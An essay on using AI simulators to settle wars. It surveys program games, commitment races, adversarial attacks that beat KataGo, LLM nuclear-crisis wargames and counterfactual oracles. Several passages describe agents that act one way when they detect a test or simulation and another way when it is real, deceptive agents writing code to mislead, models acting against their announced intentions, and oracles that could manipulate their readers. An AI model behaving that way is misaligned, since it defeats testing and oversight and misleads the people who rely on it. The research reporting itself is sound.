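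The other condition is that the agents can't distinguish a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable agent could always detect a simulation by running some randomly chosen experiment. An agent with such a test could cooperate when simulated and defect when real. If both agents did this, the real agents would see only cooperation in their simulations and then defect against each other.

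### Changes the other side can't see

Duclaux and colleagues give a general version of this failure. They consider programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as which family of AI models the opponent belongs to or how it answered some test questions.

They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it might submit and whatever it might learn about the other side, it could switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but makes any move the player likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomizes over programs are exactly the original game's equilibria in which neither randomizes over moves, so letting the players observe each other adds no new outcomes of this kind.

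Suppose both sides in the escalation game submit programs that hold back unless they detect something suspicious. Either side could replace its program with one that looks identical but escalates. The other program would detect nothing wrong and hold back, so the cheater would get 80 instead of 50. The fair outcome is therefore not an equilibrium. The two lopsided outcomes are still equilibria, because in those neither side gains by changing its move, even if the change goes undetected.

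An observer could read a million lines of its opponent's code and learn nothing useful if the line that decides the move is somewhere else. A program that tests its opponent on a thousand situations has the same weakness if the opponent can behave differently in the thousand-and-first. Duclaux and colleagues note more generally that tests can deter bad behaviour by AI systems only if the systems can't tell test inputs from real ones.

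When the whole program is visible, any deviation can be detected. Between the two extremes, more information seems to help programs cooperate. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged in simulated populations. The researchers leave open whether more transparency always increases cooperation, because new information also changes how the programs behave.

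The theorem means that a simulator can't base a settlement on a program that either side can secretly replace. Suppose both armies submit programs that hold back, and the simulator predicts a peaceful stalemate. If each army could switch programs just before a real conflict, the stalemate wouldn't be an equilibrium of that conflict, even if the simulator ran both programs perfectly.

### Committing before looking

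An agent that expects to be simulated can also act before any simulation begins. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because giving in has better consequences than fighting. It also makes threats if it expects others to give in. So when two of them meet, the one that commits first can get much more than the other.

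Kokotajlo counts a commitment as "first" if the agent makes it before learning of its rival's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. Suppose one side in the escalation game simulates the other and finds that it is irrevocably committed to escalating. The simulating side's best response is to hold back and take 20. If it had committed to escalating before running the simulation, its rival might have discovered that commitment and backed down instead. Simulating an opponent helps predict it, but can also put the simulating side at a disadvantage.

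Each side can therefore either commit without looking or look before it decides. If one commits and the other looks, the one that commits gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both commit, they get nothing. Let us say that if both look, they find a fair settlement and get 50 each. These are the payoffs of the escalation game, with "commit" in place of "escalate" and "look" in place of "hold back". Deciding earlier leaves the sides with the same problem, except that they now know less about each other.

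Committing to be reasonable might not prevent this. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They judge bullying by different but respectable theories of fair division. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two sides share 100, but the first can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 37.5 and the second 62.5. If the first side has committed to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 112.5. When they meet, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lead them to war.

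One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and commit to something more flexible. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early pushes them to decide before they have thought carefully, when they may not yet be very wise. He adds that AI systems might find it easier than humans to make drastic commitments, because they could change their own code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. The argument is most convincing when an agent expects its rival to look at its commitment before choosing. If the rival also commits without looking, an early commitment can't influence the rival and only makes a disaster more likely.

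A reply on the same forum, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defend itself simply by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author had withdrawn this claim by April 2025 because of a potentially fatal flaw, and now argues only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Even without that flaw, two sides that both committed before simulating each other could still make incompatible demands, the risk DiGiovanni pointed out.

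*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that commitments can also bind AI agents to cooperate when they would otherwise face strong pressure to defect, and that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully. But a commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it. This gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents, and makes a mistaken commitment harder to undo.

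### Keeping the other side guessing

States can also create uncertainty about their own strength. Fearon assumed that states already have private information when they start bargaining. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have no private information and can invest in military capacity before bargaining. Meirowitz and Sartori show that, in a large class of models, each state has reasons to keep the other guessing about how much it has invested, even though this risks war.

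For example, suppose a defender holds a territory worth 100 and secretly decides whether to spend 10 on defences, which would raise its chance of winning a war from 0.2 to 0.6. War costs each side 10. The attacker then makes a single offer, and they fight if the defender refuses it. The lowest offer the defender will accept is 60 − 10 = 50 with defences and 20 − 10 = 10 without them.

If the attacker were sure that the defender had built defences, it would offer 50, but then the defender could have saved the money and still received 50. If the attacker were sure that there were no defences, it would offer 10, and the defender would have done better to build them and fight, for 60 − 10 − 10 = 40. Neither choice can be predictable in equilibrium, for the same reason that neither side's choice of front can be predictable in the two-front game. The defender builds defences two times in three,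 and the attacker offers 50 three times in four. One time in six, a low offer meets a well-defended territory, and the two sides fight a war that both could have avoided.

If the attacker in this example could make a trustworthy inspection, the defender would always build the defences, the attacker would see them and offer 50, and nobody would fight. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) reports that Meirowitz and Sartori also found a peaceful equilibrium when states could reveal their capacity perfectly. An inspection also prevented a battle in 1862, during the American Civil War, when a Confederate general demanded the surrender of a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff, so the Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their artillery, and he surrendered.

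Lindsey argues that states may refuse to reveal information even when they could do so easily and be believed, because an opponent that learns what a state can do also learns how to fight it. Before the Allies invaded Sicily in 1943, they led Germany to believe that they had a large army in the eastern Mediterranean, ready to attack Greece, and Germany moved forces away from Sicily. If the Germans had learned that this army didn't exist, they would have known to concentrate on Sicily. In Lindsey's model, both strong and weak states can have reasons to hide what they can do, and war can result from overestimating an opponent as well as from underestimating one.

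In the two-front game, an attacker that has already fixed its plan, keeps it secret and fights a defender using its equilibrium odds expects 48 − 10 = 38, where 10 is the cost of war. If it instead shows the defender its plan to strike North and they settle at the resulting odds, it avoids that cost but gets only 30, because it has lost the surprise. An attacker that could still choose its front at random could reveal its odds without losing anything, but a state can't decide at random, at the last minute, whether it has a second army.

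A simulator that both sides trust could avoid this trade-off by reading each side's secrets without passing them on. The verdict must not reveal them either, as a verdict of 0.30 would in the two-front game. Unless both sides have committed beforehand to accepting the result, the side that expects to lose most from such a leak has a reason to refuse the simulation, even if a settlement would leave both better off than fighting.

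## How well do AI systems predict opponents that adapt?

An attacker in the two-front game doesn't need to predict the defender, because it can calculate its equilibrium odds. In most real contests, nobody can do that calculation. Each side plays an imperfect strategy, and how well it does depends partly on whether its opponent finds the flaws. Researchers have studied this by training one AI system to beat another, and by asking AI systems to forecast each other's moves.

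### A superhuman player with a blind spot

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, a process that in idealised form converges to an equilibrium, so one might expect years of such training to leave few weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this by training an adversary program solely to beat KataGo.

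The researchers froze KataGo so that it couldn't learn during the experiment. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming its opponent would choose the same moves it would. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from games against the frozen copy.

The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing that went into KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and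 then capturing the whole ring, a threat people easily see coming.

KataGo beats professionals, while the adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo. A simulator that relied on the two programs' results against other players would therefore wrongly give KataGo nearly the whole prize, and so would one that relied on KataGo's own forecasts. In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. If the players had stopped halfway and divided a prize of 100 according to that estimate, KataGo would have received more than 99 for a game it went on to lose.

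Go is a constant-sum game, so perfect play would be safe even against an opponent with a copy of the player's program. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and no one can compute perfect play. A player is safe against an opponent that can predict it only to the extent that the player can find its equilibrium strategy.

The adversary also didn't need an exact model of KataGo. An exact model would have to repeat KataGo's search every time the adversary considered a reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines. The adversary instead used a simpler model that predicted KataGo's moves without any search. The exact model did no better in tests where KataGo examined up to 128 positions per move. An earlier adversary, which got KataGo to end games too soon, did need the exact model. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, that adversary won 88 percent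 of games with the exact model and 15 percent with the simpler one.

Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not practised against. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its game records and won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. Other people have since used the strategy against several other programs.

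The experiment tests how an opponent can exploit a program it is able to run. The adversary learned on a copy and could have finished learning before its first real game, so this approach could work even in a war, which usually happens only once. A real enemy would probably not have a copy, however. Settling a war by simulation makes this more of a concern, because each side has to let the simulator run its program, and a leak would let the other side practise against it.

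### Each defence meets a new attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08 percent, started from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued the contest with later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table combines their results with one from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

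| KataGo network | Adversary | Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on the attack | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on the attack for longer | Trained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
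| May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | Trained again | 65,536 | 56% |

Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but not enough to stop adversaries from beating it. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that beats the December 2023 network without using a ring of stones, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, and training it took 6 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

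Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. After each round, the defender won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it had just trained on, as long as it looked far enough ahead. The attacker then trained against the new defender and usually began winning again. The last attacker won 42 percent of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, though its training had used 26 percent as much computing as the defender's. A new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, after using less than 5 percent of the defender's computing.

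In the two-front game, published forecasts repeated in a cycle of four. In the KataGo contest, each side kept what it had learned and could usually beat all the other's past versions, so the contest didn't return to its starting point, but the result still depended on which side had trained last. According to *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the work, new attacks on the defended networks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make KataGo take too much computing to exploit.

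Tseng and colleagues built the first professional-level Go program based on a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on scanning for local patterns as KataGo's network does, but the ring attack beat it too. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play training, because a program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

### Forecasting a rival in a simulated crisis

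KataGo could not detect that its opponent was unusual, because it treats every opponent as a copy of itself. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can assess a particular opponent and revise that assessment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

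Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They acted simultaneously. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The table compares the models' forecasts with what their rivals did.

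| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average of actual minus forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Payne's main text attributes the average errors to games without a deadline, while his appendix attributes the same averages to the whole tournament. The share of forecasts within 50 points may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the steps are close together at the bottom of the scale and far apart at the top. A model that forecast a diplomatic protest (3 points) would count as right if its rival sent troops on border raids (50 points). So would a model that forecast a final nuclear warning (950) if all-out nuclear war (1,000) followed.

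GPT-5.2 regularly predicted more restraint from its rivals than they showed. Payne attributes some of its mistakes to projection. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 explained this as poor self-control and didn't consider that it might be deliberate. This projection resembles KataGo's assumption that its opponent would play as KataGo would.

The models made some of their worst forecasts when a game was about to end. In one game with a limit of 12 turns, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850), and won. In another game, Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725). A random accident then turned this into all-out nuclear war, because Payne's simulation sometimes makes an action more extreme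 than the model intended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through such an accident.

Before losing these two games, Claude had written that desperation might make GPT-5.2 drop its restraint, and Gemini had written that GPT-5.2 often acted differently from its announcements. Both still forecast milder behavior, relying on the record GPT-5.2 had built up over previous turns. A low average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator would predict the right winner. Claude forecast best overall but lost four of its six games with deadlines against other models.

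These games test reactions to past play. Each model saw its rival's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and the worst betrayals stayed in its memory for longer. A model could use its rival's memory to mislead it. Claude did what it announced 84 percent of the time when the announced action or the crisis was at a low level, but when it reached the middle of the scale, it went beyond its announcement 70 percent of the time. No model saw its rival's forecast before acting, so the games don't show how a model responds to a forecast of its own behavior. This would be easy to test with Payne's design by showing each model its rival's forecast and measuring how much the forecast errors grow.

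The models lost nothing by starting a nuclear war in the games, and some scenarios pushed them towards one. In one, they were told that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. They might behave the same way in a real crisis, or they might have avoided concessions because the aim of the game was to win.

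### The same model in a different set-up

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of the highest level it reached in a game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall among the eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference in wins. But Payne used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

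A simulator that ran a perfect copy of GPT-5.2 in a crisis without a deadline would therefore have expected it to give way, and would have been badly wrong about the same crisis with a deadline. Small details of the set-up can matter as much as the opponent's program.

Earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma found similar effects. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played the game in several languages with the same rules and payoffs. All of them were most likely to defect constantly in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In English and Chinese, they tended to repeat a move that had worked and change one that hadn't. Language affected the models' strategies more than the choice of model did. In the tournaments reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's success depended on the likely length of the game and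 on its opponents, though the models also had recognisable styles.

The kind of game matters too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models became alike in competitive games, but their cooperation varied by developer and generation. A simulator could therefore use one model as a rough stand-in for another in something like the two-front game, but hardly in the escalation game, where the result depends on each side's willingness to give way.

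Even games between two copies of one model can be hard to predict from general principles. In Payne's games, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond the lowest level of nuclear threat (125). Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Each copy of Claude believed the other would carry out its threats, which made both escalate faster. Each model played only one such game, and the scenarios differed, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

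Models that see a long record of play notice when an opponent changes strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 well-known strategies. The models did as well as the best of these, such as tit for tat, or better, and they detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. But they adapted to changes less well than humans. Detecting a change within a few rounds would also be too slow in a crisis where a single surprise on the last turn decides the outcome.

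If a model's choices are hard to forecast, an opponent gains less by studying it. However, choices that vary with the set-up may still be predictable within one set-up. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studies whether language models can randomise as an equilibrium requires in a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, and whether they can follow given odds when there is no opponent. The paper warns that people who delegate decisions to the same model may inherit the same biases, so an opponent could learn the biases from one copy and exploit them in another, much as the Go adversary did.

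In the two-front game, such a bias would lower the attacker's chance of winning. An attacker that strikes North 60 percent of the time instead of 40 wins with probability 0.42 once the defender has learned this and always guards the North. One that strikes North only 20 percent of the time wins with probability 0.34, because the defender then always guards the South. A model that has trouble randomising could avoid both losses by calculating the odds and using a random number generator to choose the front.

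### Reading the opponent's program

In program games, players can read the opponent's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Some smaller models did no better than chance unless they reasoned step by step.

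Programs that made random choices were harder to classify. This is partly unavoidable, since a program that cooperates 95 percent of the time in each round will cooperate ten times in a row only about 60 percent of the time. The test is also much easier than predicting a rival, because the researchers found the right answers just by running each program for ten rounds, and none of the programs could react to the model reading it.

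The next experiment allowed such reactions. Two agents, both based on the language model Kimi K2, each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game, and each program received the other's code when it ran. After seeing the results and each other's code, the agents wrote new programs, ten times in all. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to deceive where it would help.

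Another language model judged the programs and found that only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead its reader. Even so, they did not do substantially better than their opponents. When the researchers calculated how a population of the three types would evolve, the agents that only maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the result depended on which type was more common at the start.

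The programs analysed their opponent's text most in the first of the ten contests and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted, and the judge found a link to the opponent's previous program in all but 9.9 percent of later programs. But they mostly responded to what the opponent had done in the previous contest instead of writing programs that examined its current text. In the two-front game, an agent that did this would always be prepared for the opponent's previous strategy, even if the opponent had since changed it. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that looked ahead, but it assumed that the opponent would take whatever was best at the moment, which doesn't require reading the opponent's program.

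The experiment tests how agents react both to having their code read and to past play, and the agents relied more on past play when they had it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their agents could read all of each other's code, which real opponents rarely can, and that the models may have learned the standard strategies for the prisoner's dilemma from their training data. Both players were also the same model with different instructions, so they wrote code in much the same way, which two AI systems from rival developers would be less likely to do.

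## What should the simulator predict for its answer to be well defined?

A forecast of a war can be quite far off and still produce a settlement, because a settlement only needs a division that both sides prefer to fighting. How far off it can be depends on how much the two sides would lose by fighting.

### How exact the verdict has to be

Suppose the attacker thinks it would win with probability p₁, while the defender puts the attacker's chance at p₂. The prize is worth d to each, and each would lose c by fighting. According to Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, what a state expects to gain by fighting is the least it will accept in a negotiation, because it can always go to war. The attacker therefore needs a share of at least p₁d − c, and the defender needs at least (1 − p₂)d − c. Both can get what they need if these add up to no more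 than d, which simplifies to

(p₁ − p₂)d ≤ 2c.

In the two-front game, d is 100 and c is 10, so the two estimates can differ by up to 0.20. If both sides accept the game's value of 0.48, the attacker's share can again range from 38 to 58. All four forecasts of definite moves (0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90) give shares outside that range, while the 0.50 that came from programs simulating each other gives a share inside it. The defender could reasonably argue for 0.48 instead, but it would still rather keep 50 than fight for an expected 42.

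No split works if each side expects to be the one that reads the other's plan. The attacker then expects to win with probability 0.60 and will accept no less than 50 of the 100 at stake, while the defender thinks the attacker will win with probability 0.30 and will accept no less than 60. A split could suit both only if each side lost at least 15 by fighting.

Two sides in this position might notice that they can't both be right. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argue that if both sides are willing to fight, each should infer that it has misjudged the other. If each side allows even a one in six chance that it is the one being read, the estimates become 0.55 and 0.35, and a split exists again. Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay's model lets a side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight, which real states usually can't do.

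Lawsuits have the same structure. *The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate* describes a plaintiff who is sure of winning against a defendant who is sure the plaintiff will lose. They have no basis for settling unless the legal fees are very high. By the inequality above, the fees would have to total at least the sum in dispute. Under the British rule, where the loser pays both sides' fees, optimists are even less likely to settle because each expects the other to pay. If the loser of the two-front war had to cover both sides' losses, the tolerance would shrink from 0.20 to 20/120, or about 0.17.

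The inequality shows that a good split exists, but the two sides may not agree on one. Suppose the attacker knows it would win with probability 0.6, while the defender thinks 0.6 and 0.3 are equally likely. The defender's average estimate is 0.45, so any share for the attacker from 50 to 55 would suit both. But if the defender can make one final offer, it does better to offer 20. An attacker with a 0.3 chance would accept, leaving the defender 80, and one with a 0.6 chance would fight, which is worth 30 to the defender. The defender therefore gets 55 on average, compared with 50 if it offers 50, which either attacker would accept. So the defender offers 20, and the attacker, whose chance is 0.6, goes to war.

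Fey and Ramsay (2016, *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*) found that when both sides have private information, war can break out even if both are almost completely pessimistic. A side that is slightly stronger than it might have been wants to show this by demanding more. A simulator can prevent both kinds of failure if the sides agree to let its verdict fix the division, because then neither side makes offers.

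### Four things to ask for

The verdict in the two-front game must come within 0.10 of a number that depends on what the sides ask the simulator to predict. There are at least four candidates.

| What the simulator predicts | What is definite | What can still react | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war that would have happened without a simulator | What these two sides would have done | A side that prepared to be simulated, or that hears the verdict and can still fight | Some real wars to check the forecasts |
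| A contest between programs that both sides submit | The result, once the programs are in | The choice of program | The contest may reward different skills from the war |
| The game's value, or the range of its equilibrium outcomes | One number in a constant-sum game, otherwise a range | Nothing in a constant-sum game, otherwise the choice within the range | It doesn't describe how these sides would really play |
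| An equilibrium that both sides choose | One pair of strategies | The bargaining over which pair | The simulator no longer settles who gets what |

### The war that nobody simulated

A side that complains about a verdict usually means that the war would have gone differently if nobody had simulated it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a design for this kind of prediction, a counterfactual oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. They were worried that an AI system that only answers questions could use its answers to manipulate the people who read them.

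With some small probability, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and then scores the answer. This is called an erasure. The score follows a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it really expects. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens next. Since it can earn a reward only when its answer had no influence, its best policy, and the one it learns, is to report what it expects to happen if no one reads its answer.

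Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned its basic profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70 percent of its basic profit plus 60 percent of the forecast, because investors and customers reacted. A company with a basic profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

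For that company, a forecast of 6 is correct about a world without forecasts, and a forecast of 10.5 is self-consistent, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Both forecasts are well defined. A simulated settlement that promises each side what it would have got by fighting seems to need a forecast of the first kind. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle's situation as two worlds, the actual one and one where nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends only on the second.

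In a dispute, erasure would mean that the simulator occasionally seals its verdict and the two sides fight. The verdicts it announces would then predict how a war would go if nobody had heard a verdict, so the circle of corrections in the two-front game would never start. If the simulator sealed one verdict in a hundred, losses from fighting over a hundred disputes would total 20 instead of 2,000. But the simulator learns only from the sealed cases, and two AI systems may have only one dispute ever.

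Sealing a verdict also doesn't help if the two sides can run another simulator. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Two armies about to go to war would be very tempted to ask again if the first verdict were sealed.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) limits erasures to the model that the system uses to choose its answers. A simulator built this way would need no real wars, but we would then have no real case to check whether its prediction of the unsimulated war was accurate.

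Either design removes only the effect of reading the verdict. The weak country committed itself to fighting any invader because it expected to be simulated, and it would still be committed if the simulator kept its verdict secret. To remove the effect of that expectation, the simulator would have to predict what would happen in a world where nobody had ever expected a simulation, and no experiment can produce that world once the simulator exists.

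### A side that refuses has learned something

Even a perfect forecast of the war that would have happened without the simulator may differ from what a side gets if it refuses the settlement after seeing the forecast. For example, an attacker might have found a path through a marsh that would let it win with probability 0.6 if the path stayed secret and 0.2 if the defender blocked it. Without a simulator the defender would never have known about the path, so the correct forecast is 0.6. But a defender that expected to win easily can tell from this number that it has overlooked something. If it is still free to refuse the settlement, it can search, block the path and fight. The defender then expects 70 from war, compared with 40 from the settlement, while the attacker expects only 10 from war, compared with 60 from the settlement.

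The sides can avoid this by binding themselves before the simulator runs, but the danger then arises instead when they decide whether to sign. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, study what happens when a side's refusal to take part tells the others something about it. If the sides then have to compete, they do so with changed beliefs, so the value of refusing depends on what the others conclude from it.

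The change can make refusing more or less profitable. In one of their examples, several firms want to form a cartel, and each privately knows its own costs. A low-cost firm gains least from joining. If it refuses, its rivals conclude that its costs are low, expect it to produce a lot, and cut their own output. This makes refusing more profitable and the cartel harder to form. Similarly, a defendant who turns down a settlement may look innocent, and the plaintiff may drop the case. In their third example, refusing hurts the seller. A seller who refuses a proposed procedure for setting a price seems to value the object highly, which makes the buyer less willing to pay for arbitration.

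In war, this suggests that refusing helps when the rival responds to a strong opponent by backing down rather than by looking for the secret. The attacker with the marsh path would make the defender suspicious by refusing, so it has an extra reason to sign. An attacker hiding a fleet that is obviously unbeatable might do better to refuse and let its rival infer that it is strong.

Cramton and Palfrey also propose a rule for what the others should conclude from a refusal. The others should look for a group of types, such as firms with costs below some level, that would gain by refusing if everyone concluded that the refuser was in the group, while every type outside it would rather take part. Without some rule like this, the value of refusing isn't well defined.

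A failed settlement attempt can change a conflict a great deal. Balzer and Schneider (2019), in *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration*, show that the best arbitration procedure can be found by finding the best arrangement of what each side will know if the case is fought after all. Their *Managing a conflict* (2021) applies this approach to lawsuits in which only each party knows whether its own cost of producing evidence is low or high, and the party with the better evidence wins everything.

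For example, suppose evidence costs a weak party three times as much as a strong one, and each party is strong with probability 20 percent. Under the procedure that settles the most cases, about 9 percent still go to a hearing. By then, one party thinks its opponent is strong with probability 60 percent, and the other with probability 40 percent. The hearing is very different from one held without a settlement attempt, and it is cheaper on average because unevenly matched parties spend less on evidence.

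Two features of their procedure would suit a simulator. What a party learns from a failure doesn't depend on what it told the mediator, so nobody can gain information by lying. Every pair of parties also faces some risk of a hearing, so reaching one isn't clear proof of strength.

A simulator can also reveal less by giving rougher answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits an oracle to a short list of safe answers. With a tolerance of 0.10, five answers (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) cover every case. The sides learn less from five possible answers than from a hundred, but an answer of 0.5 would still alarm a defender that had expected 0.2.

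### Programs in place of armies

The sides could also decide the division by a contest between programs instead of a prediction of the real war. Each side submits a program by a deadline, and a referee runs the programs against each other on an agreed model of the battlefield. A time limit, a default move for programs that exceed it, and random numbers drawn after the deadline ensure that there is always a result. An attacker whose program always strikes North has no grounds to object to ending up with 0.30, since it could have submitted one that randomised.

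Each side still reacts to the other, because it chooses its program while guessing what the other will submit. If both can see the other's code and resubmit, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could, they may keep replacing their programs. Only the deadline makes the result definite, and the sides may disagree about whether their last versions were typical.

The tournament format matters as well. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students* (2025) compares programs that bid for tasks in auctions, some written by language models and others by people before such models existed. The human-written programs included the top eight finishers in a 2020 student knockout tournament. The paper cautions that these weren't necessarily the best eight programs, and some of them lost to simple baseline programs. A knockout eliminates a program after a single loss, so even a program with a 70 percent chance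 of beating each rival survives three rounds only about a third of the time.

A contest between two submitted programs has a related weakness, since it measures how well one program does against one other program under particular rules. The adversary that beat KataGo would win a contest against it and lose the next one to an amateur. A country with excellent soldiers and poor programmers could lose a dispute that it would have won by fighting. Rules closer to real war would reduce this problem, but the sides would have to reveal more to write them.

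In the escalation game, two real armies that both escalate ruin the region. Programs can't, so the contest also needs a rule for when both programs escalate. If the sides divide the region equally, escalating is always the better choice, since it earns 80 instead of 50 against a program that holds back and 50 instead of 20 against one that escalates. Both programs will escalate, and each side will get 50. If neither side gets the region, the programs face the right incentives, but the settlement can waste the whole region it was supposed to save.

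### A number that publishing doesn't change

Armstrong and O'Rourke have a useful test for questions to an oracle whose answers people will read. A good question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on whether anyone knows it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

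By this test, the value of a constant-sum game, such as 0.48 in the two-front game, is a good prediction target, and who will escalate in the escalation game is one of the worst.

In a general-sum game, the simulator can report the whole range of equilibrium outcomes. This is sometimes enough, because a split that gives each side as much as its best equilibrium is at least as good for both as any equilibrium. Take the version of the two-front game with three equilibria, in which each side loses an extra 70 when the armies meet. If each side also loses 20 in every war instead of 10, the attacker's best equilibrium is worth 70 and the defender's best is worth 20. Any share for the attacker from 70 to 80 then satisfies both, and nobody has to decide which equilibrium they would have played. With the original loss of 10, the best outcomes are worth 80 and 30, which add up to more than the prize,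 so no split satisfies both. The same problem arises in the escalation game, where the best outcomes add up to 160.

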